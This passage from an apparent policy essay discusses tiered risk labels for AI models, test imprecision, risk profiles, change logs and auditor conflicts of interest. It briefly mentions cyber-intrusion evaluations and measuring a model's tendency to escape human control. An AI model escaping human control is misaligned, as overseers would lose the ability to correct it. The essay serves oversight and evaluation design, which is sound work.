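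One such model can make a label almost useless. If the developer of the model at 12 got it into the lower tier without making it any safer, the lower tier would contain the models at 1, 2, 3 and 12, with an average of 4.5, and the upper tier those at 4 and 8, with an average of 6. The label would then explain only about 3 percent of the variance. The best protection against this is a power to designate models below the threshold, like the Commission's. This power makes supply slightly less predictable, because a developer can no longer be sure that staying under the threshold will keep a model in the lower tier.

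More tiers also require more accurate tests. Suppose a test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a model's true risk is in the middle of its tier. The test puts the model in the right tier only 38 percent of the time if the tier is 2 points wide, but 95 percent of the time if it is 8 points wide. With narrow tiers, an unchanged model could move up or down a tier from one test to the next.

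The strongest case for coarse tiers in AI is that current tests are too imprecise to support finer ones. In ten attempts each at breaking into a simulated network, one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as another, but that was too few runs to establish which was better. Measurements of a model's tendency to escape human control are probably even less reliable. Two or three broad levels are enough for such risks until the tests improve.

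### Profiles, expiry dates and change logs

A risk profile can accompany a broad tier, with separate results for areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception. An insurer could then see that two upper-tier models differ greatly in the danger that concerns it. Each result should include a margin of error, the date of the test and the safeguards in place at the time. A profile would be harder for a small buyer to understand than a single label, and detailed results on weapons could help people who intend harm. Regulators could keep those details private and publish only a range.

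An expiry date on the tier would stop buyers from relying on an old assessment. The tier might lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer loosened a safeguard. But testing costs money, and a queue at the laboratories could leave safe products without a valid label. To keep supply predictable, a product could stay on sale with its label marked as out of date, unless there were signs of serious danger.

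Change logs would take much less work, since a developer already knows when it retrains a model or adjusts a filter. Each entry could give the date, the subject affected and whether the company tested the result. A virology researcher would then have known to try Claude Opus 5.5 again in November. Attackers could read that a company had loosened its biology filter, so the log shouldn't explain how the filter works. A long list of trivial entries would be nearly as unhelpful as no log, so the log should mark changes that customers may need to test themselves.

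Outsiders need to check these records, because a developer may miss a change or leave it out. The auditor Schellman says that certification under AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents, already involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests every quarter. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a quarterly test will find it after about six weeks on average. Small daily checks could shorten that delay by showing when to run a full test.

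Keeping testers independent is a harder problem than cost. The company behind AIUC-1 evaluates agents, certifies them and also works in insurance. If it carries part of the insured risk, it has a reason to reject dangerous agents, but it also earns money by certifying and insuring more agents. A regulator could limit this conflict by choosing the testers itself and charging developers a fixed fee, whatever the result.
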